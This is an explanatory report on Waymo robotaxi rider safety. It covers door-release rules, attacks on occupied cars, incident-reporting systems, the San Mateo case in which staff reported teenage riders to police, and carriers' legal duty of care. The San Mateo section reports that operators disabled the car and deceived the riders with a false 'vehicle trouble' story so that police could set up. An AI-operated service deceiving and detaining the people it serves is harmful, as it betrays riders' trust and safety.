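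Granting the petition only starts the process, and NHTSA may still decide against a new standard. The petitioner asked for the rule to apply to cars sold from January 1, 2030. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Bloomberg that he did not expect manufacturers to have to comply before 2030, even if the work went quickly. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety was more pessimistic, telling Kovac that other vehicle safety rules had taken up to 15 years. The rule would apply only to new vehicles, so robotaxis already on the road could keep their current doors.

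In May 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that could speed things up by making NHTSA require accessible mechanical releases inside cars with electronic latches, but neither chamber had passed it by late July. China plans stricter requirements for inside and outside handles from 2027, according to 郑's *美国公路交通安全局：研讨隐藏门手安全标准* (2026). Begeek's *Tesla pousse les autorités américaines à revoir les règles sur les poignées* (2026) reports that Tesla and Rivian have already begun to redesign their handles and manual releases.

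### Keeping attackers out and letting riders escape

A robotaxi's doors have to keep attackers out but also let riders escape a fire, because crowds have burned robotaxis. A well-designed door can do both, with a lock that disconnects the outside handle and a mechanical release inside that opens the door even if the car has no power.

Access for rescuers is harder to arrange, because an outside release that works without the operator's help could also work for an attacker. Representative Robin Kelly of Illinois has introduced a bill that would require both manual releases and a way for first responders to get into a car that has lost power. Waymo currently tells responders to phone for a remote unlock if there is time and they see no smoke, fire or sign of battery heating, and to break a window if they need to get in immediately. That is sensible, but an attacker can also break a window,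 so a locked door mainly gives riders more time.

Opening a door also keeps the car from leaving, and Waymo recommends that responders do this to stop a Jaguar from driving off. Cars routinely get stuck when riders forget to shut a door, and *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (Min, 2026) reports that the company pays gig workers to close them. The consequences could be much worse during an attack, because the car can't drive away if a stranger pulls a door open, or if a rider runs and leaves one open with a companion still inside.

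A rider therefore has good reason to stay behind a locked door while someone is only kicking the car. Once the car is burning, though, getting out is almost always safer than staying, even with hostile people nearby. An electric car's battery gives off toxic vapors when it burns or gets very hot, and a remote agent may take up to a minute to answer. A fire that starts outside might leave the electronics working longer than a severe crash would, but riders cannot count on that, so they need a door handle that works without power, software or anyone's permission.

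## What happens to riders when people outside attack the car, and how often?

In the attacks riders have described publicly, the car usually stood still for several minutes while the riders waited inside with the doors locked. Most of the attacks ended when the attackers lost interest or moved away. No account describes an attacker getting into an occupied car, and the only physical injury a rider reported was a possible cut from broken glass. It is hard to know how often such attacks happen, because the main federal reporting rule covers crashes and the press hears of only some cases.

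### The Fulop case, January 2026

Doug Fulop, a tech worker, was riding home in San Francisco with two other passengers when a man crossed the street in front of their Waymo, turned back and began screaming at him. The man punched the windows and tried to lift the car and open its locked doors. He yelled that he wanted to kill all three of them for giving money to a robot. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, a reprint of a New York Times article, gives the fullest account of the attack.

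The riders called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be OK with the doors locked. The riders could not drive off themselves because the car's software does not let a rider take over from the driver's seat. Fulop did not think it was safe to get out and run from a man who was threatening to kill them.

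Bystanders then began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. The attack had lasted about six minutes. Police arrived shortly afterwards.

Waymo's reassurance proved correct, since the doors and windows held, but Fulop thought a window could eventually have broken. The reply suggests that the event response team does not use its limited ability to move a car while a person is close to it.

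A police report that the Times reviewed supported Fulop's account. The report probably records what people at the scene told officers, who arrived after the attack, but that is still better evidence than a memory recounted weeks later. Waymo did not dispute the story. Its spokesperson, Katherine Barna, called the incident very unfortunate but a "rare occurrence" and said the support team had stayed on the phone with the riders. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy.

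### The Watson case, May 2026

Two men approached Sherman Watson's robotaxi while it was stopped at a light in San Francisco's Marina District on May 9, 2026. One grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed where it was. Watson asked remote support to move it, but they declined, according to *Incident 1599* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. The men climbed on the car and smashed its windows. Watson said he feared they would kill him. He reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

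Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, adds that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson was in the front passenger seat as the windshield shattered. Watson also said he couldn't honk the horn. He may not have found the control, or Waymo's limit on how often riders can use it may have stopped him.

This case is more serious than Fulop's because a man standing on the hood can reach anyone in the front seat once the windshield is broken out. Watson apparently avoided worse harm because the men did not try to reach him.

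There is less evidence for this case than for Fulop's. Barmann and the database entry both rely on a single San Francisco Chronicle story, which relies largely on Watson's account. The car's video could confirm or correct that account, but Barmann reports that Waymo refused to give it to Watson, apparently because it saw no proper legal basis for the request.

The police recorded the attack as "malicious mischief", the heading in California's penal code for vandalism and related property crimes. According to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo, as owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. If that is right, a rider who wants the police to pursue an attacker may depend on the company's willingness to press charges.

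### Other attacks with riders on board

Several similar incidents were reported in San Francisco in 2024. In one, a man approached a Waymo stopped at a light on Market Street, pawed at the door handle and knocked on the window. The rider yelled at him to go away. The man pulled out a knife, waved it for a moment, then shrugged and left. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes this and other cases from that year, and reports that Waymo did not answer the outlet's questions about rider safety.

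In September 2024, two men blocked a Waymo carrying Amina Green, a technologist and writer, by standing in front of it. They asked for her phone number while she shouted at them to move, according to 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic*. Another video from that month showed graffiti taggers surrounding a car with a man and his dog inside. The Star also mentions three women who screamed as vandals spray-painted their car, and a man who tried to disable an occupied car by interfering with its sensors.

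Riders who get out during an attack risk being locked out. In one case, men were jumping on and off a stopped Waymo, and the women riding in it stepped outside. A bystander who filmed the scene said the car then locked them out. The women were still near the men but no longer had the car's protection. A frightened rider might not realize that the doors could lock behind them.

In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying the technology writer Anders Sorman-Nilsson. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open up, then gave up and rode away after about five minutes. Sorman-Nilsson told the Times he had felt safe. He said that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, and that he knew the car's cameras were recording the men.

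That recording is less useful to a rider who cannot get it, as Watson found. Being recorded did not stop the e-bike riders from surrounding the car, though it may have discouraged them from going further.

In July 2022, a crowd in San Francisco's Mission District jumped on a Waymo that a company employee was driving manually and covered it with spray paint. The employee was "eventually able to direct the car safely out of the crowd", according to a Waymo statement quoted in InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California*. "Eventually" suggests that even a human driver could not leave at once. But the employee could look for a gap and drive through it, whereas Fulop had to wait for the attacker to wander off.

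### Attacks on empty cars

The most destructive attacks have involved cars with nobody inside. On February 10, 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and set off fireworks inside it, and the car burned (Mollman, 2024, *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*). Waymo confirmed that the car was empty when the attack began, and no injuries were reported, according to Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*.

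Demonstrators burned five more Waymos during protests in downtown Los Angeles in June 2025, and the company suspended service in parts of the city, according to Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026). Those cars were apparently empty too.

It is hard to tell from these fires how much danger riders face. The fires show that a crowd can destroy a robotaxi before anyone stops it. In Chinatown, firefighters arrived within minutes of the attack starting, and the car was already on fire. But many people who would burn an empty car might hold back if they saw someone inside. The man who attacked Fulop's car did not hold back, and he directed his anger at the riders for paying to use it.

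Other attacks do little or no damage. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Denver police believe one man has egged Waymos about 30 times since the company launched there in September 2026, sometimes after blocking their way. A rider could be frightened when a stranger blocks the car and throws things at it, even if they are only eggs. The article does not make clear how many of the cars had riders.

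People were attacking the cars before the robotaxi service began. Waymo began testing vans in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017, and people attacked driverless vehicles there nearly two dozen times over two years, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*, which reproduces a newspaper report. The people at risk in a test vehicle are usually employees, so these attacks don't belong in a count of endangered riders.

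### Prosecutions and Waymo's lawsuits

Prosecutors in San Francisco have brought at least two cases over repeated attacks on Waymos, and both treat the attacks as damage to property.

In July 2024, San Francisco prosecutors charged Ronaile Burton with 17 counts of vandalism for allegedly damaging Waymos on 17 occasions over three days in June. The District Attorney said cameras in the cars had recorded every incident. Burton pleaded not guilty, and a judge agreed to keep Burton in custody as a possible risk to public safety, KQED reports.

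The second case began in August 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) describes four alleged attacks by Walker Reed Quinn between July 4 and August 11. In the last, Quinn allegedly yelled incoherently at a Waymo with a passenger inside and stomped on the windshield until it caved in. Prosecutors also alleged that he committed the offenses while on release in other felony cases, one involving damage to a Waymo.

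All four charges against Quinn were for vandalism, including the one for the attack on the occupied car. The announcement lists no charge for threatening or endangering the passenger. Prosecutors may have lacked evidence that Quinn meant to harm anyone, and vandalism is easier to prove when a camera has filmed the damage. But a vandalism charge for a caved-in windshield looks much the same whether or not anyone was in the car, so criminal records are a poor way to find attacks on riders.

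The need to prove damage can also prevent a prosecution. In Denver, the district attorney's office said it did not believe the eggings were a crime "because there was no damage", though officials were still investigating. Waymo disagrees, saying it has to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them.

Waymo itself also sued two San Francisco Bay Area residents in July 2024, for a total of about $271,000, according to The Independent's *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis* (2024). The suit against one defendant, Burton, alleged damage to the tires of 19 cars and sought about $22,000 in compensation and $66,000 in punitive damages. That leaves roughly $183,000 for the other suit. Such claims may deter people who expect to be identified and have money to lose. They compensate the company for its cars, so a rider who was hurt or frightened would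 have to sue separately.

### Which attacks must an operator report?

No system records attacks on occupied robotaxis as a separate category. The table shows how the existing systems apply to the Fulop and Watson cases. The entries for the regulators are interpretations of their rules, not official rulings on either case.

| System | Fulop: threats and blows, no reported damage | Watson: broken windows |
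|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash reporting order | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |
| CPUC quarterly data | Reportable as a complaint or a claim of assault or harassment | Reportable in the same way |
| California DMV's 2026 incident deadlines | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| AI Incident Database | Depends on published reports | Listed as Incident 1599 |

Whether the federal rule covers an attack depends on its definition of "crash". NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. If a man blocks a car and shouts threats, there is no crash because there is no impact. If he punches a window without damaging it or hurting anyone, there is an impact but still no crash. If the window breaks, the definition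 appears to be met, even though the car was standing still and the man struck it.

The driving system must also have been engaged during the impact or in the 30 seconds before it. A robotaxi waiting for someone to get out of its way would presumably meet that condition. The operator then has five days to report the crash if, for example, someone goes to the hospital for treatment or a truck tows the car away. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage also go into that report if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved, as it would be when the attacker is on foot.

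At least one attack has entered the federal data this way. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's report of a July 2022 incident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a pedestrian ran toward a Waymo and its test driver braked to a stop. The pedestrian then jumped on the hood and broke the windshield. Waymo filed the report under an earlier version of the order, but NHTSA says the definition of a crash has stayed consistent since 2021.

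Attacks may still be hard to find among the crash reports. The details are likely to be in the free-text narrative, and a company can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of it as confidential business information. There are also many reports to search, since NHTSA expects about 5,400 a year involving automated driving systems.

In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects proposals to add near misses with no physical impact, which would increase the burden on companies, and to require companies to report total mileage. NHTSA explains that the order is meant to give early warning of vehicle defects, not to compare companies' safety rates. That is a reasonable purpose, but a car that stays stopped when someone attacks it is usually working as intended, so a system built to find defects is likely to miss the problem. NHTSA can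 still investigate based on complaints or news reports, and it plans to write the order into its regulations, which would give the public another chance to comment.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger service in the state, asks for the most relevant information. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires operators to report each incident separately, with its time and location. They must also state whether there was a complaint, whether anyone claimed assault or harassment and of what type, and whether the company paid anyone. A rider's claim is enough to be reported, even without a damaged car or a police report.

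The rule replaced quarterly totals, which gave the number of assault and harassment claims but no details of individual incidents. The CPUC wanted to see patterns by place and time of day, and thought that complaints might warn of danger before a more serious incident. Someone studying attacks would need the same details to see, for example, whether attacks cluster around certain streets late on weekend nights.

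The California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page posts Waymo's files with some fields redacted because the company claims they are confidential. In August 2026 the page still listed these claims as "currently under review", including claims about data from spring 2022. The page does not identify which fields are redacted. If the entries for assault and harassment are visible, they could support a much better estimate of how often people outside attack riders than news reports can. The entries would need sorting, though, because an assault entry could equally concern two passengers in the same car.

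The CPUC also collects data on "stoppage events", in which a car is stopped when it should be moving. An attack might appear in this data too, but it is debatable whether a car should be moving when a person is standing in front of it.

California's newest rules may not require companies to report attacks on robotaxis. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their approval on April 28. Companies must give the DMV details of any incident involving their cars within 72 hours, or within 24 hours for a serious case that needs priority review, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. In context, these deadlines seem to follow a police notice that a robotaxi has broken a traffic rule, although "any incident" on its own would include an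 attack. If so, they would not apply when a robotaxi is attacked after stopping for a man in the road, because stopping for him breaks no traffic rule.

The rules leave the CPUC's separate requirements in place, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. A 2024 California bill, *CA AB3061*, would have required manufacturers to report "the assault or harassment of any passenger" to the DMV starting in July 2025, but it did not become law.

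Two public databases try to track harms from AI more broadly, and both depend on what others publish. The AI Incident Database groups published reports of the same event into one entry. Its entry on Watson is based on one article and describes the events as reported or alleged.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize news. In its entry *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco*, the summary describes the attacks, but the explanation of why they count as an incident mistakenly describes a dangerous left turn across oncoming traffic. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views. A researcher who counted entries without reading the articles behind them could easily get the wrong number.

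### How often do these attacks happen?

The cases described above include two attacks on occupied Waymos in 2025, one by the men on e-bikes and one in which Quinn allegedly broke the windshield. Waymo provided 15 million rides that year, so the minimum rate is one reported attack per 7.5 million rides, though this figure is not very informative.

California's data gives a similar figure for spring 2026. Platform Aeronaut, which compiles the CPUC's files, counts 4,476,069 trip records for the second quarter. The records include unfulfilled trips, so there were fewer rides than records. The attack on Watson is the only one described here from that period.

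Rates per mile are harder to interpret. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by early December 2026, according to Stumpf. The accounts above include roughly ten attacks on occupied cars, or about one per 27 million miles. But the cars drove many of those miles without a rider, and a car is most exposed when it is stopped, so a trip across a busy nightlife district may carry more risk than a much longer one through the suburbs.

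The true rates must be higher, because most frightening encounters never become news. The attack on Watson's car smashed its windows, yet the Chronicle did not report it until ten weeks later. A rider whose car was blocked for two minutes by a drunk man might tell a few friends and forget about it. Most of the 2024 cases became known because somebody posted a video of them.

The estimated attack rate depends heavily on how many attacks the press missed. If it reported only one in a hundred in 2025, there was one attack for every 75,000 rides, or six or seven a week at half a million rides a week. If it reported one in ten, there was less than one a week. The public data don't show which assumption is closer.

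News reports can also make attacks look more common than they are. The Times article on Fulop reached readers through The Star, a summary on Hoodline and possibly the OECD's monitor, so counting articles would count one attack several times. Some of the videos from 2024 may show the same event from different angles.

Any average risk would also hide large differences between riders. Most of the known cases come from San Francisco, and the two worst happened at night. Waymo also carries many riders in Phoenix and other cities that appear much less often in these reports. Local journalists may pay more attention to robotaxis in San Francisco, but a person riding home late there could face a risk well above the national average.

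Waymo's description of the Fulop attack as rare is therefore plausible, but the company has published no figures to support it. It could count the support calls in which a rider reported someone outside trying to get in, damaging the car or making threats, and publish the total alongside the number of rides. Separate figures for each city and for incidents in which support called the police would be even more useful.

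The number of attacks will probably grow with the fleet even if the rate stays the same. Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, told Gazetteer SF in 2024 that this was a "scaling issue", one of many problems that arise as a fleet grows from 100 robotaxis to 1,000 and then 10,000. At that time the outlet found no report of a robotaxi passenger suffering a violent assault or robbery. The incident in which Watson may have been cut happened about a year and a half later, when Waymo had thousands of cars.

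Even an accurate count of attacks would not show whether riders are worse off than in an ordinary taxi, because some passengers have more to fear from the driver than from people in the street. Green felt "like a sitting duck" while the two men blocked her car, but she still considered Waymo safer than ride-hailing, where drivers had made her uncomfortable or watched videos while driving.

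## What happened when Waymo reported two 15-year-old riders to the police?

On the afternoon of July 6, 2026, Waymo staff saw two riders apparently firing a gun out of a moving car in San Mateo and called the police. Staff stopped the car in a parking lot and told the riders it was having trouble, which gave officers time to get into position. The riders were 15-year-old boys, and the gun was a toy that fires water beads. Police searched the car and released the boys to their parents without arresting them.

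Nearly every detail comes from Jeanine Luna, a spokesperson for the San Mateo police. Waymo declined to comment to one television station and did not answer questions from several other news organizations, and the coverage does not include the boys' side. When several outlets agree, often Luna told them the same thing. The main checks on her account are the photos and video that police posted and a bystander's pictures.

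### From the call to the release

*Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026) reports that the bystander's photos show the boys hanging out of the car's windows. Luna told Phan (2026), in *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns*, that a Waymo representative called the police "around 2:10". *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* (Stumpf) cites a police statement to CNN that the call came at around 2:00 p.m. The accounts give no other times, so it is unclear how long the boys sat in the stopped car before officers reached them.

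KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026) has the fullest version of the call. Waymo reported that the riders looked drunk on the cabin camera and were firing what appeared to be a gun out of the window. Staff described a black firearm that the riders raised and lowered, passed back and forth and hid from passersby. Staff also said they saw it recoil.

Some of that was wrong. A toy that shoots soft beads has little recoil, so whoever was watching probably misread a movement of the boys' hands. It is also unclear how confident the caller sounded, because Luna may have left out words such as "possibly" when summarizing the call for reporters. A recording would show whether the caller said it might be a toy.

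Phan reports that someone at Waymo kept watching the riders live and gave officers updates. The company also shared the car's location and told police it was pulling the car over. The car stopped in a shopping center parking lot near El Camino Real and 20th Avenue.

It is unclear who chose the parking lot. The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens drinking* (2026) says Waymo steered the car there, but the driving system normally picks where to stop after staff end a trip. Luna told the television station KRON that Waymo had disabled the car in a place where officers could set up safely. The car may have stopped there by chance, but if staff chose the place to suit the police, they went beyond the written procedure in Waymo's safety plan.

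Waymo then told the riders that the car was having trouble. Luna called this a "ruse" and said it let officers "set up and get into position". Waymo had disabled the car, and no one has reported a fault in it.

Police made what they call a high-risk traffic stop, in which officers expect that someone in the car may be armed. About half a dozen officers ordered the boys out, according to KTVU. The Mercury News' *Driverless Waymo Car Calls Calif. Police on Teens Accused of Drinking* (2026) reports that the police photos show five officers, one with a dog. Officers could talk to a Waymo representative through the car's communication system during the stop. The boys cooperated, and nobody was hurt.

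Officers found the toy gun, backpacks and an open container of alcohol in the car. The toy was a painted-over SplatRBall gun, and police also photographed two Powerade bottles full of orange beads, according to 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens for Allegedly Drinking*. Luna told KTVU that the beads can be dangerous if fired from a moving vehicle or if they dry out and harden. So the police might have had a reason to stop the car even if Waymo had recognized the toy, though probably not with weapons drawn.

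In a Facebook reply to a woman who had accused them of overreacting, police said they learned only afterwards that the riders were minors (quoted in Conway, 2026, *Some People are Trying to Make a Controversy Out of Waymo Reporting*). Yet Waymo says it uses its cabin cameras to check whether passengers are adults, and an employee was watching these two live. Either the employee did not notice how young they looked, or the information did not reach the officers.

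### Where the accounts differ

Two accounts of the incident each contain an easily corrected error. *Waymo Robotaxi Drives Law-Breaking Riders Straight To Police* (Hawkins, 2026) says the car took the boys to a police department, but it stopped at a shopping center. Carscoops' *A Waymo Turned Robocop On Two Teens Drinking And Firing Toy Guns* (2026) says police arrested them, which Luna denied.

Other differences are harder to assess. The table also includes Petrow-Cohen's (2026) *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* and Hot 105's *Waymo car delivers misbehaving teens to California police*, which draws on local television.

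| Question | What the accounts say | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who called the police? | Waymo staff (Phan, Stumpf); the car itself (Petrow-Cohen); other drivers as well (Conway) | Waymo staff. Conway gives no source for the other calls |
| Were officers already at the parking lot? | Yes (Hot 105, citing KRON); no, the car waited for them (Petrow-Cohen) | Probably no, because police say the boys could have left before officers arrived |
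| Were the doors locked? | Yes (Hot 105, citing KNTV); the boys "were not locked in" (Ding, quoting Luna) | Probably not in a way that kept the boys inside |
| What weapons did officers have out? | Stun guns (Phan); guns (404 Media) | Probably both |

The police objected to the phrase "guns drawn on kids", but they seem to have objected mainly to the word "kids". They said they were responding to reports of gunfire and did not know the riders' ages. They did not clearly deny that officers had drawn guns, and reporters who watched the police video describe weapons pointed at the car.

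### Could the boys have left?

The claim that Waymo locked the boys in is weaker than the headlines suggest. Hot 105 cites KNTV for saying that Waymo remotely stopped the car and locked the doors, but goes further in its own opening line, saying the car prevented the boys from leaving. Yahoudai (2026) makes the claim in the headline, *Waymo Locks Two Rowdy Teens in Car Until Police Arrive*, but quotes Luna's denial in the text. That article is also marketing for a law firm that represents injured people.

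Both versions may be accurate. Waymo may have locked the doors only against people outside, and a reporter who heard that they were locked could easily have assumed that the boys were stuck inside.

Luna's direct, on-the-record denial is better evidence than a secondhand summary. But Luna was defending a police operation that had drawn criticism, and did not explain how police knew the doors would open. Police may have tested a door or asked Waymo. The car's records could confirm or refute the denial, because they should show whether anyone sent a lock command and whether anyone inside pulled a handle.

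Even if the doors worked, the boys could have left only after the car stopped and before armed officers arrived and surrounded it. During that time, Waymo was telling them that the car had broken down.

Even if the boys were free to leave, the false story could have given officers time to prepare. A rider who thinks the car has a fault will probably wait for it to restart or for another car, as Waymo's own advice suggests, but a rider who knows that police are coming has a reason to get out.

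Luna said the boys did not leave, but no report makes clear whether they tried the doors or asked Waymo if they could go. They may have stayed because they believed the story, or they may have been too drunk or distracted to care why the car had stopped.

### Whose idea was the false story?

Luna's words suggest that the idea came from Waymo. In Phan's interview, Luna said that Waymo "did say they were able to disable the vehicle and used a ruse", which sounds as if staff acted first and then told the police. But Luna also said that Waymo disabled the car "for us", which could mean that the police had asked for it. Stumpf describes the authorities as working with Waymo's staff to trick the boys, but the quotations in the article do not establish that the police took part in the deception.

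A company that lies to its customers at the request of police is in a different legal position from one that does so on its own initiative. The call recording and Waymo's messages with the dispatcher would probably show who suggested it.

### What first alerted Waymo?

Luna told Phan that police did not know how Waymo had learned what was happening in the car, but Michigan Public reports that police said Waymo's systems had detected behavior that triggered a safety response. "Systems" could mean software or, more loosely, the whole operation, including staff. Carscoops also suggests that a witness may have contacted the company.

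The bystander's photos show the boys hanging out of the car's windows, which Stumpf gives as an example of the "urgent circumstances" in which Waymo lets staff watch live video. Software or a passerby may have alerted Waymo to this, and an employee who opened the video may then have seen the gun. This is a guess, but it would not require software that can recognize weapons.

Staff may have listened as well as watched. Waymo's support page says the company may use cabin microphones in an emergency, according to Petrow-Cohen, but no account of the call mentions anything staff heard. The Associated Press, for which Ding wrote, asked Waymo what had alerted the company and whether it had told the boys it was pulling the car over, but Waymo did not respond.

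### Charges and the cabin video

The police asked Waymo for the cabin footage, and Luna said any charges would depend on what it showed. By July 9, according to Yahoudai, police had sent an allegation of underage drinking to the county's juvenile prosecutors, while possible charges over the toy gun were still under review. ABC News' *Waymo calls police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (2026) reported on July 10 that it was still unclear whether the boys would face charges.

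A decision may have been made since then without becoming public, because juvenile cases in California are generally confidential. In September, *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026) recalled the stop but mentioned no charges or lawsuit. A law firm had pitched the stop to Conway as a dispute over passenger privacy, but a pitch to journalists does not mean that anyone planned to sue.

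The San Mateo footage probably survived, since police asked for it within a day. Waymo does not keep all its footage for long. Carscoops reports that when police investigated a man who had left a burglary at a San Francisco yoga studio in a Waymo, the company had already deleted all its footage of him. If the San Mateo video is released, it could show what staff could see, what they told the boys and how the boys reacted.

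### Other reports by Waymo about its riders

In the best-documented similar case, police found a real gun. They stopped a Waymo on 40th Avenue in San Francisco shortly before 4 a.m. on September 3, 2026, after the company reported a firearm on board. They found an AR-style "ghost gun" (a homemade weapon that is hard to trace), suspected marijuana, and mace. Police arrested two juveniles, one male and one female, and booked them into the city's Juvenile Justice Center, according to *Pair of Juveniles Arrested After Waymo Reports 'AR-Style' Ghost Gun to SFPD* (Ruskin, 2026).

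Landymore dates the stop to September 4, but Ruskin and Tom's Hardware's *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun* date it to September 3. The earlier date is probably right, because Tom's Hardware says the stop was on a Thursday, and September 3 was a Thursday. Tom's Hardware also says the rifle was loaded, but could not tell whether Waymo saw this on camera or police discovered it during the search.

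Both the police and Waymo commented on this case, unlike the one in San Mateo. A Waymo spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company had pulled the car over after detecting a "violation of our terms of service involving a firearm", and then alerted emergency services. A rider could break Waymo's terms of service without committing a crime. The reports don't include what staff told the riders while they waited.

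In both cases Waymo reported a gun and police made a high-risk stop, but only one gun was real. Two cases are too few to show how often staff correctly identify a gun. News reports are also a poor guide, because calls where officers find nothing are less likely to be covered.

The evidence for an earlier case is much weaker. Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026), citing only Reddit, mentions that Waymo reportedly turned in two men in Los Angeles for drinking in a robotaxi in 2025.

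Waymo does not seem to call the police every time riders behave dangerously. Yahoudai writes that on June 19, 2026, several boys hung out of the windows of a Waymo in Santa Monica during the evening rush hour. Most looked about 15, and one may have been as young as 10. A witness who phoned Waymo said she was told that the company could stop the car, but the car drove on for several blocks before she lost sight of it. Waymo later suspended the riders' accounts. Yahoudai mentions no call to the police. The obvious difference from the San Mateo incident 17 days later is that nobody reported seeing a gun in Santa Monica.

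These cases all concern guns, drinking or riders leaning out of windows, not damage to the car. Damage may often be discovered only after the riders have left. Schneier, the security expert, gave NPR the hypothetical example of a robotaxi that returns with slashed cushions, prompting the company to check the recording. The company could still report the riders, but it would have had no reason to keep them in the car.

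## What care does the operator owe to riders during an attack?

In California, a robotaxi operator probably owes paying riders "the utmost care and diligence", which is more than most businesses owe their customers. Once riders report an attack, the operator would have to do what it reasonably can to protect them. No court has decided whether that includes driving away. A rider might find it easier to argue that the operator was too slow to call for help than that it should have driven away.

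### Negligence and the higher standard for carriers

A rider would most likely sue for negligence and would have to prove that the operator owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an actual injury. Under section 1714 of the state's Civil Code, the ordinary duty is to take reasonable care, and Yahoudai notes that this duty applies to autonomous vehicle operators as it does to anyone else.

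Companies that carry passengers for money face a stricter rule. *CIV § 2100* (2025), part of the California Civil Code, requires them to use the utmost care and diligence and to "provide everything necessary for that purpose". CACI (2003), the state's standard civil jury instructions, quotes a 1970 decision that makes carriers responsible for "any, even the slightest, negligence". A carrier may therefore have to take precautions that an ordinary business could reasonably skip.

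The rule covers only carriage "for reward". California Civil Code's *Gratuitous Carriage Of Persons* (2010) requires ordinary care from someone who carries passengers free. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* reports that Zoox and the other companies in the state's pilot programs may not charge fares. A rider attacked in a free Zoox in San Francisco might therefore be owed only ordinary care, although a lawyer could argue that the company is rewarded in other ways, such as publicity and data.

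### Is a robotaxi operator a common carrier?

The California Court of Appeal's *Webster v. Ebright* (1992) limited Section 2100 to common carriers, meaning businesses that offer transport to the public, so the section does not apply to everyone who drives people for money. The California Civil Code's *Common Carriers In General* (2010) defines the term broadly, as "every one who offers to the public to carry persons, property, or messages", with an exception for telegrams. Gerardi lists taxis, ski lifts, escalators and mule trains among the things California courts have treated as common carriers.

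Waymo easily fits this definition, since almost any adult with the app can order a ride. Its best counterargument is probably its license, because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026) treats it as a "charter-party carrier", a category that also covers limousines. But the cases on Uber show that a license category does not settle what a company owes an injured passenger. The CPUC does not regulate ride-hailing companies as common carriers, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-028* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Uber Will Face Trial in California Rider Sexual Assault Cases* (2025) reports that San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman nevertheless ruled in July 2025 that Uber was a common carrier and owed its passengers the utmost care.

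Uber argued that it only connects passengers with independent drivers, an argument Waymo cannot make. *Uber Had 'Non-Delegable Duty,' Judge Finds In Assault MDL* (Varona, 2026) reports that a federal judge, Charles Breyer, rejected Uber's argument in April 2026. Best Law Firms' *Uber’s Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims* quotes his reason, that Uber "holds itself out to the public as a transportation provider". The ruling applied North Carolina law, so it does not bind anyone in California. But if a company that neither owns the cars nor employs the drivers is a common carrier, it is hard to see why one that runs its own driverless fleet would not be.

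Courts sometimes leave the question to a jury. In a 2016 appeal over a van that a casino ran for favored gamblers, the court found that the van service's status was a question of fact, according to a summary by the law firm Severson & Werson. Waymo could try to get the same result by pointing to its age limit and its right to refuse service.

A California initiative for the November 2026 ballot would have classified ride-hailing companies as common carriers by statute, but its sponsor withdrew it in June, the California Secretary of State (2026) announced. Uber and a lawyers' association had just agreed to a deal with stronger safety measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, California Lawyers Strike Deal to Avoid Ballot Battles* (2026). The courts therefore still have to decide the issue, and none has publicly ruled on whether a robotaxi operator is a common carrier.

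### When a carrier must protect passengers from crime

People do not normally have to protect others from criminals. Carriers are an exception, and the leading authority is the California Supreme Court's *Lopez v. Southern Cal. Rapid Transit Dist.* (1985). A group of juveniles harassed passengers on a Los Angeles bus, and an argument broke out. Someone told the driver, who did nothing and kept driving. The argument became a fight, and several passengers were injured.

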